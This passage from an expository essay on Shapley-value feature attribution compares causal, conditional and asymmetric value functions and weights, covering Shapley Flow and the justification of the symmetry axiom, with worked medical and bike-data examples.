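Even with equal weights, a mistake in the graph can change the causal values. In the chain example with the model x₂, reversing the arrow changes them from (0.5, 1.5) to (0, 2). The cause-first values change twice as much, from (1, 1) to (0, 2). If the analyst mistakes a common cause for an influence of feature 1 on feature 2, the causal values are wrong by 0.5 and the cause-first values by 1.

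### Software for both methods

The R package *shapr* has separate settings for v and the weights. Jullum and colleagues describe three user-supplied arguments: *asymmetric* restricts the orderings, *causal_ordering* lists the groups of features in causal order, and *confounding* specifies which groups have a common cause.

| Result | *asymmetric* | *causal_ordering* | *confounding* |
|---|---|---|---|
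| Conditional, equal weights | No | None | None |
| Conditional, cause first | Yes | Groups in order | None |
| Causal, equal weights | No | Groups in order | Yes or no for each group |
| Causal, cause first | Yes | Groups in order | Yes or no for each group |
| Marginal, equal weights | No | None | Yes |

The user must also choose how to estimate the distribution of the features. Asymmetric conditional values work with all the package's estimation methods, but causal values require a method that can draw samples, which excludes those that estimate v(S) by regression. Heskes and colleagues' software, built on an older version of *shapr*, assumes that the features are jointly normal, and the newer package removes this restriction.

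Causal values can take longer to compute because the program has to draw the missing features group by group. Restricting the orderings saves time. The bike data's seven features form 128 sets, but only 20 of them can occur when the three groups come in order. An analyst who weights all orderings equally needs all 128 sets, or a sample of them.

Jullum and colleagues reran the bike example with four of the five combinations, leaving out the one Heskes and colleagues recommend, the causal v with equal weights. The two asymmetric versions gave almost the same results. We should expect this when causes always come first, because the known features at every step are then causes of the unknown ones or members of the same group, and setting a cause has the same effect on later groups as observing it. Only a group whose features share a common cause can make the results differ, and here the only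 such group was the two season variables. The two versions with equal weights gave more credit to temperature and less to season than the asymmetric versions did.

### Observing one feature and setting the others

In the breakfast example, the causal v does not remove the misleading credit. Martin and Haufe assume that 15% of patients have diabetes, that diabetes raises the glucose reading by 40, and that each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4. Breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25, and the rest of the variation in glucose has a standard deviation of 10.

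One patient ate 110 grams at breakfast and has a glucose reading of 150. For a patient without diabetes, the expected reading is 109 after an average breakfast and 129 after this one. A model that gives the correct probability of diabetes would output about 0.92 for the glucose reading alone, 0.15 for the breakfast alone and 0.21 for both. The conditional Shapley values are about −0.36 for breakfast and 0.42 for glucose.

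The causal Shapley values are the same to two decimal places. Setting the glucose reading to 150 leaves breakfast at its usual distribution, so the model's average output is again high. The output falls when we then set the large breakfast. This describes the model accurately, since a larger breakfast does lower the output at a fixed glucose reading, but it does not mean that breakfast protects against diabetes.

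Martin and Haufe want attributions that say something about the disease. In their cc-Shapley values, they observe the feature being credited and set the others:

E[Y | Xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where Y is the quantity being predicted. They average these differences with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose reading, it no longer carries any information about diabetes, and neither does breakfast. Breakfast therefore gets 0.

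With this change, the method loses local accuracy. Glucose still gets 0.42, so the attributions add up to 0.42, but the probability rises by only 0.06, from 0.15 to 0.21. The totals differ because a step in an ordering may start from a different probability than the one where the previous step ended. If glucose comes first, observing it raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.92, but the next step starts from the probability after setting glucose, which is 0.15 again. No single v(S) describes both the end of one step and the start of the next, so Shapley's and Young's theorems do not apply.

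When Martin and Haufe write that they abandon the symmetry between features, they mean that the credited feature and its context have different roles. Every feature takes each role in turn, and the weights remain equal.

### Crediting the edges of the causal graph

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object in *Shapley Flow* that causal and asymmetric values both divide a fixed total among the features. When one feature affects the model's output through another, giving more credit to one means giving less to the other. *Shapley Flow* instead assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph, including those from the features to the output.

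In the chain example, x₂ equals half of x₁ plus an independent part. With x₁ = x₂ = 2, the independent part is 1. If we compare this input with one in which everything is 0, the arrows get the following credit for the model x₂:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 → feature 2 | 1 |
| Independent part → feature 2 | 1 |
| Feature 2 → output | 2 |
| Feature 1 → output | 0 |

The credit entering feature 2 equals the credit leaving it, so feature 1 is responsible for 1 and feature 2 for 2. These amounts overlap because 1 unit passes through both features. To make the credits sum to 2, we have to choose where to cut the graph. A cut just before the output gives (0, 2), the marginal result. A cut at the sources gives 1 to feature 1 and 1 to the independent part of feature 2, which matches the cause-first result.

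Wang and colleagues applied Shapley Flow to a survival model trained on health data from 9,932 people. For one person, the conditional version with equal weights gave age −0.26, as if being older reduced the risk of death. The marginal version gave age 0.10, and the cause-first version gave it 0.16. Shapley Flow showed that age raised the risk both directly and through blood pressure. But the method requires a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues call the one they drew for this example an oversimplification.

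They also claim that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, a dummy condition and *boundary consistency*, which requires an arrow to get the same credit wherever we cut the graph. Symmetry is again missing from the list, but this time they say that they assume it in the efficiency condition. Payoffs can depend on the order in which the arrows transmit their values, and the condition requires the credits to add up to the average payoff over all permitted orders, with equal weight on each.

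A model's final output is the same in every order, so this condition only fixes the total. If every feature has a single arrow to the output, the graph can be cut in only one place, and a fixed-order rule satisfies all four conditions for every model. The rule fails only for payoffs whose final value depends on the order, which no model produces. The uniqueness claim therefore relies on those payoffs to establish equal weights.

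## When equal treatment of features is justified

Under symmetry, differences between two features in cost, usual order of measurement or causal role can affect their credit only if they change v. Equal treatment is therefore justified when v already reflects every difference that should affect their credit.

Many researchers have stated this premise openly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain predictions in 2010, seven years before SHAP. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes their version of symmetry, under which feature values that influence the prediction identically receive equal contributions. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, also list symmetry among their premises. They prove that anyone who accepts Shapley's conditions must explain each output of a multi-output model separately, and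 add that combining the outputs means giving up one of the conditions, a trade-off readers can discuss only if they can see the full list.

### Equal weights as the neutral choice

Frye and colleagues gave up symmetry but still call it a "reasonable initial expectation" because it treats all features equally. They describe equal weights on the orderings as the choice that assumes least about the data. In *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Fisher agrees that symmetry may be reasonable when we have no prior knowledge. He also considers equal weights a reasonable default for debugging, where SHAP is one of several tools that each give the analyst another chance to find out when and why a model performs poorly.

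But equal weights are neutral only relative to a particular list of features, and knowing nothing about the features gives us no way to choose that list. Suppose a hospital stores a patient's blood pressure in one column and body weight in two, once in kilograms and once in pounds. If every ordering of the columns is equally likely, body weight becomes known before blood pressure two-thirds of the time. Deleting the column in pounds lowers this to half, even though both analyses treat all their features equally.

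### Comparable results and the analyst's discretion

Biccari and colleagues write that a fair division should be "independent of arbitrary conventions". *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) similarly interprets anonymity to mean that the attributions do not depend on a specific permutation of the features. With equal weights, two analysts who use the same model, features and v will get the same attributions without consulting each other.

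A shared unequal rule would also make results comparable. If every clinic in a study agrees to put the nasal swab last, the clinics can compare their attributions. The advantage of equal weights is that people can agree on them without knowing anything about the subject.

The other practical argument for symmetry is that free weights give too much power to whoever writes the explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, come close to making it. They consider asymmetric Shapley values significantly limited because the results are so sensitive to what the analyst knows about the features. They also cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson in a corporate data-science team, where stakeholders judged a model useful entirely from its list of feature importances, because some of the top features matched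 their business intuitions. An analyst free to choose the weights could produce such a list.

How much credit the analyst can move depends on how strongly the features interact. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an extreme example in which a model outputs x₁x₂x₃ and each feature independently equals 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. For an input of three ones, the Shapley value gives each feature about ⅓, while the fixed order 1-2-3 gives feature 3 a credit of 1 − ε and the other two almost nothing. By choosing which feature comes last, an analyst could give almost all the credit to any of the three. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to refute Lundberg and Lee's claim that symmetry is redundant.

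The ranges computed earlier are less alarming for the COVID-19 screening example than for the sickness example, where even the signs can change. In the screening example, the swab gets most of the credit under any weights, although fever's attribution can more than triple. Consistency offers little protection, because a bank could still choose a different ordering for each customer.

Symmetry removes this freedom but leaves other ways to manipulate explanations. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates. The resulting explanations make the models look fair, even though Kernel SHAP weights all orderings equally. The discretion argument therefore supports a limited rule that someone with an interest in the result, such as a bank answering a rejected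 customer, should use equal weights or let somebody else fix the weights in advance.

### Measurement costs

Fisher thinks symmetry is easier to justify in games than in prediction, because a game's payoff can include the cost of recruiting the players. Suppose two workers each earn 4 alone and 10 together, and the second costs 3 to hire. If we subtract this cost from the value of every coalition that includes the second worker, we get v({1}) = 4, v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 7, and the Shapley values are 5 and 2. The workers no longer contribute equally, so symmetry does not require equal pay. Fisher argues that once v includes the costs, we can reasonably treat the order of recruitment as arbitrary.

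We cannot subtract the cost of an X-ray from a prediction in the same way, because the cost is an amount of money and the prediction is the probability of a fracture. The cost instead affects the order in which doctors collect information. They almost always examine a painful arm before they X-ray it, partly because the examination would add little afterwards.

Fisher gives no figures for this example, so suppose the probability of a fracture is 0.20 at first, 0.60 after the examination alone, and 0.95 after the X-ray, with or without the examination.

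| Ordering | Physical exam | X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Exam first | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| X-ray first | 0 | 0.75 |
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.55 |

In practice the examination raises the estimate by 0.40, but its Shapley value is only half of that, because half of the weight goes to an ordering that rarely happens.

This is a good reason for unequal weights if someone wants to know how each test changed the diagnosis. It does not apply if the question is how a model uses inputs it receives all at once. When a customer enters income and debt on the same form, the order in which the bank's software reads the boxes should not affect the explanation. It is also sometimes possible to include costs in v. A hospital could define v as the financial benefit of better treatment minus the cost of the tests, but the attributions would then divide that net benefit instead of the probability of a fracture.

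A known causal order can also justify unequal weights, as in asymmetric Shapley values. Fisher suggests that choosing the weights directly may be easier for researchers than looking for a variation of symmetry that implies them.

### Duplicate columns

Kumar and colleagues use duplicate features to show how much attributions depend on what we count as a player. Their example has features A and B and a third feature, C, that always equals B. For a numerical version of the two-feature game, let the model be x_A + x_B + x_A·x_B, where A and B are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the conditional v is 1 for either feature alone and 3 for both.

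Adding C gives no new information. The sets {B}, {C} and {B,C} are all worth 1, and adding A to any of them gives 3. The table shows the Shapley values as more identical columns for B are added.

| Columns for B | A | Each column for B | All columns for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 1.1 |

Symmetry divides B's credit equally among its columns, so each column looks less important as their number grows. Their total also changes, because we know B as soon as we know any one of its columns. With m columns, the probability that we know B before A is m/(m + 1). Copying B therefore affects A in the same way as giving more weight to the order "B, then A". In the "either" game, where the features overlap, a second column would raise B's total from 0.5 to 0.67.

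This further weakens the discretion argument. An analyst who always uses equal weights can match the result of any weights on the two orders as closely as desired by choosing how many copies of A and B to add. Kumar and colleagues show that if B is a sensitive feature and C is a non-sensitive one that correlates perfectly with it, two fairness audits of the same function can report different figures for B, depending on whether they include C.

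Symmetry only partly explains why the attributions change. It makes B and C share their credit equally, but dropping it does not necessarily restore the original attributions of A and B. Kumar and colleagues write that if C is a known effect of B, asymmetric Shapley values give C nothing and leave A and B as they were without C. They are right about C, but the attributions of A and B still change if all permitted orderings are equally likely, as in Frye and colleagues' distal approach. The permitted orderings are A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. A comes first in only one of them, so it gets 1.67 and B gets 1.33. To keep both at 1.5, the analyst would have to give A-B-C a probability of ½.

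Changing v helps only if the model ignores C, the copy of B. The marginal v then gives C zero attribution, and A and B keep 1.5 each. But a model trained on all three columns may use both B and C. For example, if every feature is 0 or 1, the models x_A·x_B and x_A·x_B·x_C give the same output on all real data. When all three features equal 1 and unknown features are set to 0, the first model's attributions are (½, ½, 0) and the second's are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The attributions differ because v also evaluates the models on inputs where B and C differ, which never occur in real data.

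Treating B and C as a single feature solves the problem in both cases. A and the combined feature get 1.5 each with the conditional v, and ½ each in the two product models. We can therefore keep symmetry and either version of v, which suggests the main fault is counting one variable twice.

Grouping is harder to justify for columns that are similar but not identical. In Frye and colleagues' census data, marital status and relationship are closely correlated, but each contains information the other lacks. Neither symmetry nor any other condition on attribution rules determines whether they are one feature or two.

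### Uniqueness once v is fixed

The missing symmetry condition matters even though analysts could already get different answers by choosing a different v. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the common choices of v lead to very different attributions, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They are right that the theorem never picked out one explanation for each prediction. But once we have chosen v, symmetry and the other conditions determine the attributions. Without symmetry, we would also have to choose the weights. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves describe their version of symmetry as a natural requirement.

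Sundararajan and Najmi fix v by replacing unknown features with values from one chosen baseline input. They prove that only the Shapley value of this v satisfies a set of conditions that includes linearity, symmetry, and the requirement that changing a feature's units not change its attribution. Their symmetry condition is the symmetry of the model discussed earlier, limited to pairs of features whose values equal each other in the input and also in the baseline. The user still has to choose the baseline, but the theorem's assumption about equal treatment is explicit.

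Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes example shows what can happen when symmetry is applied to a poorly chosen value function v. They trained a linear model on data from 442 patients with ten features, seven of which the model ignores. One way to estimate the conditional v is to average the model's output over the patients who match the known values exactly. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, any one known feature identifies that patient, so v(S) equals the prediction for every nonempty set S of known features. All ten features then contribute equally, and symmetry gives each a tenth of the credit. They note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

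Unequal weights would not help, because whichever feature came first would get all the credit. Il Idrissi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that an allocation rule cannot correct a poorly chosen value function.

### Conditions borrowed from profit sharing

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that properties suited to dividing profits do not automatically make a good explanation. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree in *Feature Importance* (2023). They question why importance should be additive, especially when features interact, and ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats their criticism that Shapley values do not correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the usual axioms, apart from efficiency, offer little justification for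 explanations.

If two workers contribute equally and one is paid less, that worker can complain of unfairness, but a feature has no interest in its share of the credit. Symmetry in explanations therefore needs a justification other than fairness to the features, such as neutrality or limits on the analyst's discretion.

Equal shares can also hide differences that users care about. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features with mean 0. Its expected output is 0 until every feature is known, so the features share the prediction equally, even if one value is much larger than the others. For the values 10 and 0.1, each feature gets ½. An analyst who thinks the larger value deserves more credit has to justify this with information that is not in v.

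People also tend to select some causes over others when they explain an event. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that they prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. Kumar and colleagues quote an example that Miller's 2019 overview of research on explanation uses to illustrate this argument. In one beetle species, wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both, Lipton's argument favours the temperature as the explanation, because the wings would still have grown long if one mutation had been missing, but not at a temperature outside that range.

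If v is 1 when the temperature and at least one mutation are known and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value again gives the temperature the most credit, ⅔, but each mutation still gets ⅙. Putting the temperature last in the ordering would give it all the credit. This is another possible reason for unequal weights, but it depends on the contrast the user has in mind. Someone who wants to know why this beetle has longer wings than others kept at the same temperature needs to know about the mutations.

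### Reporting the value function and the weights

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist covers how researchers defined and grouped the features, which baseline and value function they used, how they sampled paths or coalitions, and which axioms their method satisfies. But the survey repeats Lundberg and Lee's theorem without the symmetry axiom. A researcher who relied on that version to fill in the item on axioms would leave out symmetry, the assumption that fixes the weights.

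A report of Shapley-type attributions should therefore state the value function, the weights on the orderings and the reason for each, along with the list of features. Equal weights need a reason too, even if it is only that nothing relevant distinguishes the features. The right choices depend on the question:

| Question | Value function and reason | Weights and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a column it should ignore? | Marginal, because it gives nothing to columns the model never reads | Equal, because the model receives all columns at once |
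| How did each test change the diagnosis? | Conditional, because doctors use known results to judge what they have not yet measured | Exam before X-ray, because doctors work in that order |
| How does income affect a loan, including through debt? | Causal, because a change in income can change debt | Income before debt, to give income its total effect |

If the weights are unequal, the report should also include who chose them and whether they were chosen before the attributions were seen. Including the equal-weight results lets readers see how much the choice of weights affects the attributions. For the arm fracture, a hospital would report 0.40 for the examination and 0.35 for the X-ray, explain that its doctors examine patients first, and add that equal weights would give 0.20 and 0.55.
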